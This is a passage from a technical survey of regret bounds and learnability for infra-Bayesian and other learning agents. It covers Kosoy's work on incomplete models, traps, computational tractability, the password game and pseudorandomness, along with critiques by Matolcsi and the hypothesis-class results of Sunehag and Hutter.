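Suppose the agent goes left with probability q. Its regret over T rounds is (1 − q)·T in the environment where left leads to heaven and q·T in the other. The two regrets add up to T, so for every q at least one of them is T/2 or more. Over 10,000 rounds, no learner can guarantee a regret below 5,000 in both environments.

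Incomplete models don't help with this, because each of the two environments is a model with one member. We could put both environments into a single model, but then the worst case for any definite first action is hell, so V is zero. The agent would have no regret, but only because any agent can meet a standard of zero.

Classes without traps are easier to learn. If hell released the agent after 100 rounds, a wrong first step would lose it 100 points, or 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds. Matolcsi reports a theorem of Kosoy's for environments with finitely many hidden states, where each model restricts the next state to a convex set of distributions. A class of such models is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the model. Matolcsi adds that neither ordinary learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account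 of what to do when there may be traps, which is a serious gap because death is a trap.

### Infinitely many actions

A learner with infinitely many possible actions can't try them all, so it needs models that connect the results of different actions. In Kosoy's example, an agent controls the traffic lights where one road crosses two others. Those two roads lead from the same residential neighbourhood, one to the beach and the other to the cinema. Every day the agent sets the lengths of the red and green lights at both crossings, and it gets a higher payoff when drivers spend less time at red lights.

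The expected number of trips on the third road is fixed but unknown, and so is the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. The split between beach and cinema can change from day to day with the weather, the films and the lights themselves, so the models leave it open. If leisure drivers waited longer at one crossing, in the worst case they would all go there. The light setting with the best guarantee therefore makes them wait equally long at both. To find it, the agent has to learn only the two expected numbers of trips and doesn't need to predict the split.

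In Kosoy's general setting, each model is a set of linear equations that the expected outcome of an action must satisfy, like the fixed total of leisure trips. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a set of models that fit the outcomes so far.
2. Find the model in this set with the highest V, and choose the action that achieves it.
3. Repeat that action until its average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the set.
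4. Discard the models that don't fit, and return to step 2.

With high probability the true model stays in the set, so the chosen model's V is at least as high as the true model's. If the action earns roughly what the chosen model guarantees, the agent has little regret. Otherwise, the outcomes show that the model is wrong. This can't happen often, because the algorithm discards a substantial part of the set each time it does.

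Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after T rounds is at most of order

R·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√T / S,

plus a term that hardly grows with T. D_Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe the models, and D_W is the number of independent equations in each. R is large if the equations respond much more strongly to some changes in the outcome than to others.

S measures how close the equations come to allowing no outcome at all. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a model requires the expected outcome to lie on a certain line. A line 0.995 from the centre crosses the disc in a segment that extends about 0.1 on either side of its midpoint. Moving the line outward by 0.005 shrinks this segment to a single point, so an error of 0.005 in the line's position can change the worst outcome by about 0.1. This makes the model's guarantee hard to estimate. S is about 0.1 for this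 line and zero for a line that only touches the disc.

No algorithm can improve on the √T rate, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, for which this rate is known to be the best possible. Kosoy also proves that any bound of this form must get worse as R grows or S shrinks.

It matters that the models are equations, because inequalities can be very hard to learn when there are infinitely many actions. The two-button models were inequalities, but these cause no trouble with only two actions. Kosoy describes a family of models in D dimensions that come ever closer to a single inequality on the expected outcome. Near that limit, every learner's regret over T rounds, averaged over the models, is at least of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 101 the exponent is 0.98, and with payoffs between −1 and 1, her formula gives a regret of at least about 1,600 over 10,000 rounds.

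Some classes allow much faster learning. Suppose a false model has a V at least as high as the true one and leads the agent to choose a worse action. If that action's expected outcome always differs from everything the false model allows by at least a fixed margin g, the agent discovers the mistake within a few trials, and its regret grows only in proportion to ln T. This applies to a repeated game in which the agent doesn't know the payoff table. For a three-by-three table, the main factor in the bound is 9^(17/3)/g, or about 2.5 million if g is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the bound isn't useful until more than 20 million rounds have passed.

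### General models and longer episodes

Appel and Kosoy replace the linear equations with arbitrary convex sets and ask what makes a class of models learnable. Their answer uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for complete models. Suppose the agent has an estimate of how the world responds to its actions, and consider the models that its observations could distinguish from this estimate by at most a small amount ε. The coefficient is roughly the regret the agent still risks against these models when it chooses its actions as well as possible.

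The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can make good estimates, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The coefficient can stay large when nothing happens until the agent guesses a password correctly, because all the possible passwords look alike until then.

The estimates come from a betting market like Kosoy's earlier one, with one bettor for each model. Unlike her earlier theorem, this market's guarantee includes a rate. With k models, the squared errors against a true model add up to at most ln(2k/δ) with probability 1 − δ, however many rounds there are. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, this total is at most about 12.2.

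An agent also needs to avoid payoff estimates that are consistent with a true model but too high. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, a true model implies that an action pays at least 0.7 on average, and the action actually pays 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor can't profit from the mistake. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor that makes money whenever the forecasts overstate the payoff. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this limits the total overestimate in 10,000 rounds to about 470, with probability 99%.

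For linear models, this approach improves the factor D_Z² in Kosoy's earlier bound to D_Z. It also covers problems where an action can affect later steps. The agent goes through T episodes of H steps each. At each step it sees which of S states it is in and chooses one of A actions, and the model allows a convex set of distributions over the payoff and the next state. Every episode starts from the same state, so a mistake has no effect beyond its episode. The approach treats a whole policy for one episode as a single action of a bandit. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, there are 4^100 policies that don't randomise, too many for a bound like Exp3's, which grows with the number of actions, to be useful.

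Appel and Kosoy prove a regret of at most about H·√(S³·A·T), again up to logarithms, if the total payoff of an episode is suitably limited to about 1. In the example this is about 632·√T, which is less than T only after about 400,000 episodes. The best earlier bound grew faster, as T^(2/3), but depended less on the number of states. Adjusted for the different payoff scales, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 40 million episodes.

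### Predicting a set of possibilities

Learners that only predict can also use incomplete models. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that may predict several labels at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true model rules out. Suppose the labels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the true model allows only odd numbers. If 3 occurs, "1 or 3" is correct. "1" is wrong because it leaves out 3. "0, 1, 2 or 3" is wrong because the model rules out 0 and 2, so a learner can't guarantee a correct answer by naming every label.

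Kosoy proves that every class falls into one of three groups, based on the lowest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N predictions. Up to logarithmic factors, this number stays constant, grows as √N or grows as N, with no rates in between such as N^(3/4). For 10,000 predictions, the last two rates mean about 100 and about 10,000 mistakes.

In two papers, the learner only has to give one acceptable label, so in the example it could always answer "1". *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares learners that find out whether their answer was acceptable with learners that don't. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) applies such a method to predicting sequences, using models that allow several labels at a time.

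### Which learners a computer can run

A regret bound limits how many rounds an agent needs, but the computation in each round may still be impossible in practice. Kosoy's 2024 thesis ignores computing time, and Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for episodes is not efficient. Exp3 is efficient, but only if the list of actions is short.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient learner for a case with infinitely many actions. The actions and the outcomes each form a ball, the payoff is linear, and each model consists of linear equations on the expected outcome that stay away from the touching case described above. The learner's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and its computing time grows polynomially in T and the size of the problem.

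The learner keeps a region, shaped like a stretched ball, representing the pairs of actions and average outcomes it has found to be possible. It plays the action with the best worst case in that region, and if the average outcome falls outside, it enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log T enlargements can happen. The learner may never find the whole true model, but it doesn't need to know about any freedom the model allows that Murphy never uses.

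A simpler version of the algorithm plays each action for a fixed block of n rounds. It loses up to n in each of the few blocks that enlarge the region, and about √n in each of the T/n other blocks. Ignoring logarithms, the total is

n + T/√n.

The regret is smallest, up to a constant factor, when n = T^(2/3). For a million rounds, n is 10,000 and the regret is of order 10,000. The improved version recalculates the average after every round and ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduces the regret to order 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to the language model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

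Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient learner would also give an efficient method for a large family of problems where nobody has found one. This happens, for example, if the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made up of all probability distributions over a finite list. Such lists are among the most natural applications, so this is a severe limit. Even an agent that already knew the true model could not efficiently find the best action unless all the other problems in the family also have efficient solutions. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best action is easy but learning the model is hard.

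The definition of an efficient learner requires regret below T^c for some fixed c < 1, where T is the number of rounds. If average regret only had to approach zero at some speed, a learner could count as efficient without learning anything in a realistic lifetime. For example, a learner that needed 2^100 steps of computation could act arbitrarily for the first 2^100 rounds and only then do the computation. Its computing time would still be modest compared with T.

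### Whether low regret is enough

Low regret guarantees only that an agent comes close to the standard set by its true models. Matolcsi uses examples to ask whether this guarantee makes the agent behave sensibly in a world that its models only partly describe. He sets out his more general doubts in a companion essay, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*.

Suppose an agent sees a sequence of bits and loses 3 points for each 1 and none for each 0. It also loses 1 point each time it presses a red button instead of a green one. The buttons don't affect the bits, so it should always press green. A foolish policy would press red as long as the bits alternate 0 1 0 1 … and switch to green forever once the pattern breaks.

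An ordinary learner whose models are all biased coins can follow this policy and still have low regret. Under any such coin, the pattern breaks so soon that the learner presses red at most about 2.2 times on average. If the bits alternate forever, it presses red forever, but the regret bound doesn't apply because this environment isn't one of its models.

An infra-Bayesian agent whose models only restrict the probability of a 1 to an interval has the same problem. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 1, so that Murphy can choose every bit. If he shows only 1s, the agent loses 3 points a round. If he alternates the bits to make the agent press red, it loses an average of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 points. Murphy therefore prefers to show only 1s, which breaks the pattern at once, and the policy has low regret. When the bits do alternate, the agent loses 2.5 points a round instead of 1.5, but this is still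 within the bound of 3.

The class needs a more specific model to rule out this mistake, such as one that requires every other bit to be 0. If that model is true, a sensible agent never loses more than 1.5 points a round. The foolish policy can lose 2.5, so its regret grows by 1 point a round.

The more specific model doesn't have to describe the sequence completely, which Matolcsi finds is an advantage over ordinary learning theory. Suppose a 1 appears at exactly those positions whose number is square-free, meaning that no square greater than 1 divides it. This is true of about 61% of positions. No model with finitely many states generates this sequence, so an ordinary learner with such models can have low regret and still press red whenever it sees the pattern.

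A simple incomplete model puts a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the other positions open. Up to two thirds of the bits can then be 1s, so an agent that presses green loses at most 2 points a round. An agent that presses red when Murphy shows it the square-free sequence loses 3·0.61 + 1 ≈ 2.8 points a round. An agent with low regret against this model therefore can't keep pressing red on that sequence, even though the model covers only part of the pattern.

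The advantage disappears if things go better for the agent than its models explain. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. One day the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If none of its models limits how bad the rest of the world can be, the agent is already doing far better than the worst case. It could touch the stove and still be above the standard, so its regret would stay low. Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, since a model that accounted for most of the good luck would make the agent careful again.

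We could try to add models in which the stove burns and everything else loses the agent at most c points a round on average, for many values of c, but it is hard to choose the period for the average. A model might require at least one good observation in every ten rounds, but an environment with longer and longer runs of bad observations would eventually violate every model of this kind. Averaging over the agent's whole life would avoid that, but then the models would depend on how long the agent lives. Matolcsi illustrates this problem with a model in which a stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and then turns things to gold. The agent could test this model only by touching stoves for half its life.

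An agent that chooses the policy with the lowest average regret under a prior avoids some foolish behaviour that other low-regret policies allow. For example, an ordinary Bayesian agent never presses red if it knows that its actions don't affect its observations and one of its models gives every finite sequence a positive probability, because any plan that includes pressing red would do better with green. This is no longer guaranteed once the agent considers that its actions might affect its observations.

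In Matolcsi's example, an environment sends a Bayesian agent messages in Morse code, each promising a long run of good observations if the agent keeps pressing red until a certain round. Every promise is false. With a suitably contrived prior, the agent still believes each new message, because the only models that make such messages likely are those in which the promises are true. An infra-Bayesian agent can fail in the same way. It reasons that if Murphy were free to send any bits, he would have sent worse ones, so something must be forcing him to send the messages and keep his word. A prior that favours simple models might solve the problem, but it might do so for both kinds of agent.

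Matolcsi concludes that the guarantees we can currently prove are "pretty weak", though better than those of ordinary learning theory. The later papers add rates and larger classes of models, but their bounds still do not cover payoffs above the standard.

Kosoy accepts a weaker standard than the best single action in hindsight in exchange for assuming less about the environment. In the traffic example, drivers might suddenly change their routes when one light becomes a second longer, so the agent may learn little about the next setting from the results of the last. The stronger standard can also be impractical. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of episodic problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length, while regret against the worst-case standard does not.

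## Extending the patterns an agent can represent

The guarantees in the last section hold for a class of models that someone specified in advance. An agent that starts with a few simple patterns might still be able to use them to reach a larger class. This claim could mean any of three things:

- The agent considers more hypotheses as time passes.
- The agent becomes more selective about which computations it spends time on.
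- The agent uses a pattern it has learned to express another one that was previously too large to represent.

The existing theorems about adding hypotheses assume a list written in advance. Most of the work on selective computation and on building one pattern from another consists of sketches and conjectures.

### Turning pairs into symbols

The copied-bit sequence illustrates how one pattern might make another representable, though it doesn't prove this for any particular agent. Suppose an agent predicts the next bit with a table that has one entry for every possible combination of recent bits. If the agent has room for only 16 entries, its table can cover the last four bits. Now suppose each even-numbered bit is the opposite of the even-numbered bit four pairs earlier. To express this rule, the table would have to cover the last eight bits, which takes 2^8 = 256 entries, more than the agent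 has room for.

Once the agent learns that the odd-numbered bits are copies, it can treat each pair as one symbol. The rule then depends on the last four symbols, so its table has 2^4 = 16 entries and fits. If every bit appeared ten times in a row instead of twice, the table over raw bits would need 2^40 entries, about a trillion, while the table over symbols would still need 16.

The symbols save space, but they don't give the agent any new information. As long as the copying holds, only 16 of the 256 combinations can occur just before an even-numbered bit, so an agent that added entries only when it met new combinations could also predict those bits with 16 entries. Solomonoff induction gains no new hypotheses from the symbols, since its class already contains every computable rule. The symbols help an agent that has little memory and a fixed way of using it.

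The agent also depends on the first pattern. If a copy fails, the agent has no symbol for a pair such as 0 1, and if it misses one bit, it will pair up the wrong bits from then on. Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes*, describe this difficulty in general terms. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can either reject the law or revise the concepts it used to state the law. They say a realistic agent would have to learn laws and concepts together, but their own framework assumes that it already has the concepts.

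The same paper sketches a way for known laws to make new ones easier to reach. The agent generates new laws at random, and it considers a law τ with probability

2^−K(τ | s₁, …, sₙ),

where s₁, …, sₙ are the laws it has already suggested. The exponent is the length of the shortest program that can write out τ with the help of those laws. If a law takes 40 bits to write from scratch but only 10 with the help of earlier laws, its probability rises from about one in a trillion to about one in a thousand. The agent multiplies this by the probability that the law is true given its observations, so a simple variation on a known law still has little chance if the data contradict it. Sunehag and Hutter present this as an ideal and don't prove how much faster such an agent would learn. No program can compute these lengths in general.

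### Adding hypotheses over time

Kosoy's convergence theorem already covers a market that admits gamblers one by one. But the full list of gamblers never changes, so the market can't learn a pattern that no gambler on the list can detect.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, prove similar results for agents that act. Their basic agent has a finite set of deterministic environments and works as follows:

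1. Find the environment in which the agent could earn the most from now on, and follow the best policy for it.
2. Discard every environment that the observations contradict.
3. If this includes the environment the agent was following, return to step 1.

Suppose the true environment is in the set. As long as the observations match the environment the agent is following, it earns what it expected, which is at least as much as any policy could earn in the true environment. If they don't match, the agent discards that environment, which can happen at most 999 times in a set of 1,000. The agent may never discard some false environments, but these do no harm if they never lead it to choose a worse action.

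For an infinite list, the agent starts with a few environments and adds others one at a time. It counts the steps at which the environments it already has predict different rewards for its chosen action. After t steps, it may add the next environment only if this count is below a budget N(t), which grows without limit.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that every environment on the list eventually enters the set. If the agent also introduces at most about N(t) environments by step t, where N(t) grows more slowly than t, the fraction of steps at which it makes a mistake tends to zero. The theorem requires the true environment to be on the list. They state it for an agent that cares only about its next reward and explain how to extend it to agents that plan further ahead.

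A faster-growing budget lets the true environment enter sooner but allows more disagreements. Suppose the true environment is the 1,000th on the list. If N(t) = √t, the true environment can't enter before about step 1,000,000, and the agent might make a mistake at every step until then. If N(t) = t^(3/4), it could enter after about 10,000 steps, but by step 1,000,000 this budget allows about 31,600 disagreements, compared with 1,000 for the slower one. The agent can't avoid this trade-off by no longer adding environments once the true one has entered, because it usually can't tell when that has happened.

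The result is weaker for environments that involve chance. It requires every environment on the list to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true environment. It also doesn't limit how long the agent's hypotheses may disagree after each addition, so it doesn't guarantee that the fraction of mistakes tends to zero.

An agent that adds hypotheses late has to decide what to do with earlier observations, a problem that a Bayesian who considers every hypothesis from the start never faces. Philosophers of science similarly ask whether evidence can support a theory that nobody had thought of when the evidence was gathered. In Sunehag and Hutter's 2013 framework, past evidence affects which theories the agent suggests, so a new theory benefits from the old data it fits. A gambler who enters Kosoy's market late has no profits from earlier rounds, even if it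 would have done well in them.

### Combining partial laws

Sunehag and Hutter's agents can also build environments out of partial hypotheses, called laws. Each observation is a list of features, and a law predicts only some of them.

For example, suppose each observation shows 20 lights, each of which is either always on or always off. There are 2^20 possible environments, or about a million, but the agent can construct them all from 40 laws, two for each light (one that it is on and one that it is off). When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can discard every environment that uses that law.

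Sunehag and Hutter prove a bound on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is worth at least ε less than the best policy from that point on. The number is at most

(number of contradictions) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, meaning that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, each contradiction accounts for at most about 46 bad steps. An agent that treats the million environments as separate hypotheses could therefore have about 48 million bad steps. An agent that uses laws can have only 20 contradictions, because 20 of the 40 laws are true, and so at most about 920 bad steps.

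The bound doesn't protect the agent from traps. It compares the agent's performance with the best the agent can still achieve, so an agent that has destroyed itself is counted as making no further mistakes.

These laws are also less flexible than incomplete models, because the true laws must together predict every feature. A copying law can predict the odd-numbered bits, but the theorem applies only if other laws in the class predict the even-numbered ones.

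The 2013 framework fills such gaps with probabilities. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, an agent walks from its office to a coffee machine. Laws predict that it will arrive there rather than on the street, and a probability distribution gives the chance that the machine will be crowded, which is lower after five on a Friday. The agent needs this distribution in advance, so if the even-numbered bits follow no fixed distribution, it again has to assign probabilities to something it knows nothing about.

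### Choosing which programs to run

An agent with a growing set of hypotheses still has to do some computation for each one. It could save time by running only the programs whose results earn more than the agent loses while waiting for them. Suppose that in the betting game on copied bits, a program can predict the next even-numbered bit, but running it makes the agent miss ten copies. The agent shouldn't run the program if every correct guess earns 1 point, but it should if that one bit earns 50 points and each copy still earns 1.

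In the thesis *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives*, Orton (2023) considers a simpler choice, faced by a learner that receives a series of problems and has enough computing time to run B problem solvers on each. Orton proves that the learner can use a larger B to get a stronger regret guarantee. Orton also develops a framework for an agent that accumulates knowledge throughout its life and solves the manageable subproblems it encounters.

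Kosoy sketched a more ambitious design called Turing reinforcement learning. The agent can use a computer to run any program for a limited time. Its incomplete hypotheses connect programs to parts of the world, such as "this device behaves like that program". The agent learns which programs are worth running and when, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer decides which hypotheses to include and the agent spends computing time on all of them.

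The agent could also use its spare time to prepare for situations it hasn't met yet. Suppose a device behaves like a 20-bit program P that takes an hour to run, so its answers always arrive too late. A 200-bit program Q gives the same outputs in a second. By the log(1/w) bound, a learner could lose up to 200 bits learning Q from the device alone, but only up to 20 bits learning P. If the agent runs both programs in its spare time and learns that they agree, it only needs enough observations of the device to identify P. It can then use Q to act.

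Kosoy hoped to turn this into a theorem in which the agent needs enough observations to learn the physical hypothesis and enough runs of programs to learn the mathematical one, but she hadn't worked out the details. Counting runs also leaves out the work of finding Q. There are 2^200 strings of that length, so the agent would need a better method than trying each one. The agent also gains nothing when no faster program exists, as with the even-numbered bits in the second section that took 2^k steps to compute.

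This design combines selective computation with building on what the agent has learned. The agent first learns a fact about programs, which then lets it use a pattern in the world that was previously too slow to compute.

### Learning about computations

Vanessa Kosoy later renamed these agents metacognitive, because "reinforcement learning" suggests that the agent can learn its environment, which may be impossible if it contains traps. She describes the newer version in an overview of her research agenda. Besides acting in the world, a metacognitive agent can run programs, see their outputs and learn general facts about what programs do.

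The agent can consider the hypothesis "the world behaves like program P" even if it can't finish running P. Part of its uncertainty about the world is then uncertainty about what P outputs. It can even have a single short hypothesis, that the world is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, and treat everything that follows from that hypothesis as a question about computations.

The agent still needs incomplete models, because no program can determine the outputs of all programs. An incomplete model might specify only that program P always outputs an even number.

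Running a program usually has no irreversible effects, so Kosoy argues that the agent could learn about computations by trial and error even if the world contains traps. It could then use this knowledge to plan, and perhaps to improve its own learning algorithm.

In a later sketch, the agent runs programs on a simulator and then produces another program to control its actions in the world. Kosoy wrote down a precise regret condition that such an agent should satisfy, but this does not prove that any agent does. The condition ignores the side effects of the simulated computations.

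One possible starting point is the set of proved results about finite automata, which are machines with finitely many internal states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if it can ask for the output on any input it chooses, and can also propose an automaton and ask for an input on which the proposal is wrong. The number of questions it needs grows polynomially with the number of states.

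An agent can answer the first kind of question by running a program. Kosoy suggests that it might get counterexamples when its plans turn out worse than its model implied. But an automaton with a short description can have very many states. For example, one that remembers the last 20 bits has about a million. She would therefore like the number of questions to depend on the length of the description, which the existing results don't provide.

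### The search for a frugal universal prior

All these designs need an initial class of hypotheses that is large enough to be useful and small enough to learn from. Kosoy calls a prior on such a class a frugal universal prior. Such a prior is conjectured to exist, but finding one is an open problem.

An agent can learn efficiently about a Markov decision process with few states, but a realistic world has too many. Even 20 objects with 10 possible states each have 10^20 joint states. Another familiar choice, the class of all short programs, is much richer, but some of these programs run for too long or never finish.

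We could try to fix this by favouring fast programs. Schmidhuber (2002) argued that Solomonoff's assumptions about the environment were too weak because they included no resource limits, and proposed a prior that reflects efficient use of computing time. Kosoy accepts that such limits can make an agent computable, but says it is typically still far too slow.

Kosoy therefore looks for a language in which an agent can describe a world by its parts. If the 20 objects don't interact, the agent can describe them with 20 lists of 10 states, or 200 entries. One candidate language can combine parts that don't interact and processes that happen on different timescales. She says an agent can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of such a description. This solves planning once the agent knows the model, but learning the model is a separate problem. Another candidate is a logic whose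 statements are incomplete models, but she hasn't fully defined its semantics.

Kosoy also finds it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn with a frugal universal prior, which would explain why fairly simple methods succeed at such varied tasks. If so, a mathematical theory of deep learning might reveal what the prior is.

### The password game

Some short patterns take a very long time to find, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. In Kosoy's password game, the agent must enter a secret password of n + 1 bits, one bit per step. If it makes a mistake, it finds out only after the last bit and has to start again. If it enters the password correctly, it gets 1 point per step for as long as it keeps choosing 0. There are no traps, since the agent can always try again.

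A 20-bit password has about a million possible values, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. Each attempt takes 20 steps, for a total of about 10 million steps. An n-bit password takes on the order of 2^n attempts, so each extra bit doubles the number of attempts but adds only about one bit to the game's description.

The problem is that a failed attempt rules out only one of the million passwords. If a light came on after each correct bit, the agent could find the whole password with at most 20 mistakes.

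We might have hoped for a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the length of the environment's description and the time the agent needs to get from one state to another. For a 100-bit password, such a bound might be about

100² · 100 · √T = 1,000,000·√T.

After 10^14 steps, this would be 10^13, so the agent would have to earn at least 90% of the available points. But it would have had time for only 10^12 attempts, and its chance of finding a random password would be less than one in a million trillion. A different polynomial wouldn't help, because we could choose a longer password.

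Because of this game, no agent can quickly learn every environment with a short description, but many useful classes are still learnable. If the agent can also play the betting game on the copied bits, it can learn the incomplete copying model and earn 0.5 points per step without knowing the password. However, if its class also includes a model for each possible password, its regret against the true model keeps growing until it finds the password.

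Kosoy proposes a different kind of bound, which she calls an epistemic regret bound, that treats the structure of the environment differently from random details such as a password. To separate them, she uses sophistication, a concept from algorithmic statistics. We describe a string by a program and an input for that program, and require their total length to be within a few bits of the shortest possible description. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program in any such description. In the password game, the program contains the rules, and the input is the password.

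If P is the number of structural bits and R the number of random ones, the regret after T steps might be at most of order

P^α · 2^(ηR) · τ^β · T^δ,

where τ measures how long it takes to get from one state to another, and α, η, β and δ are constants, with δ < 1. For 50 structural bits and 20 random ones, with α = 2 and η = 1, the first two factors come to about 2.6 billion. A bound that was exponential in all 70 bits would have a factor of about 10^21 instead. Kosoy offers this as a form that a future theorem might take.

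### Patterns that look like coin tosses

In the password game, the agent has too little data. An agent can also have plenty of data and still be unable to find the pattern in any reasonable time, for example when the data come from a pseudorandom generator. This is an efficient program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most researchers believe both exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

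Suppose a 200-bit program expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits. By the log(1/w) bound, a Bayesian learner that could run every short program would have a total log loss of at most about 328 bits. An efficient learner that didn't know the seed would lose about one bit per prediction, or nearly a million in total. If it did noticeably better, we could use it to distinguish the sequence from coin tosses.

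If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can match an ideal Bayesian on the class of all short, fast programs. Adding the programs gradually doesn't help, because the agent can't find the right seed without a search that takes too long.

An incomplete model can avoid this difficulty if it leaves the pseudorandom part open, as the copying model does when a generator produces the even-numbered bits. But some incomplete models are just as hard to learn as complete ones. Suppose the even-numbered bits are coin tosses, and each odd-numbered bit either repeats or reverses the one before it, depending on the next bit from a generator. The rule is short and leaves the even-numbered bits open, but the whole sequence looks like coin tosses to an efficient learner.

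This also limits an agent's ability to reach harder patterns by building on simpler ones, because it has to be able to detect each simpler pattern from its own data. In the earlier illustration, the agent could detect the copying before it knew the rule for the symbols. But a pseudorandom sequence has no simpler pattern that an efficient agent could find first, and the password game gives no reward for a partly correct password.

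Orton describes a related obstacle for any general theory of agents with limited computing power. A theory that specified the best such agent for every game would have to specify the best one for a game of factoring large integers, and decades of research haven't established which feasible factoring program is best. Orton concludes that researchers usually have to choose between very general models and models that give explicit advice.

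Kosoy conjectures that pseudorandomness may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a seed resembles a password. An agent can find a 20-bit seed by trying about a million possibilities, but a 128-bit seed has more than 10^38 possibilities. A regret bound that was exponential only in the number of random bits would allow for this search. She therefore asks whether a feasible algorithm could satisfy an epistemic regret bound for a time-bounded version of the Solomonoff prior.

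Part of the motivation is a known link between pseudorandomness and compression. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program that produces a typical string within a time limit. This suggests that pseudorandom sequences might be the only thing that makes learning with such a prior hard. But Kosoy acknowledges that the result covers only the average case, which makes the evidence much weaker. The conjecture also depends on a definition of sophistication for programs with limited running time, which she leaves open.
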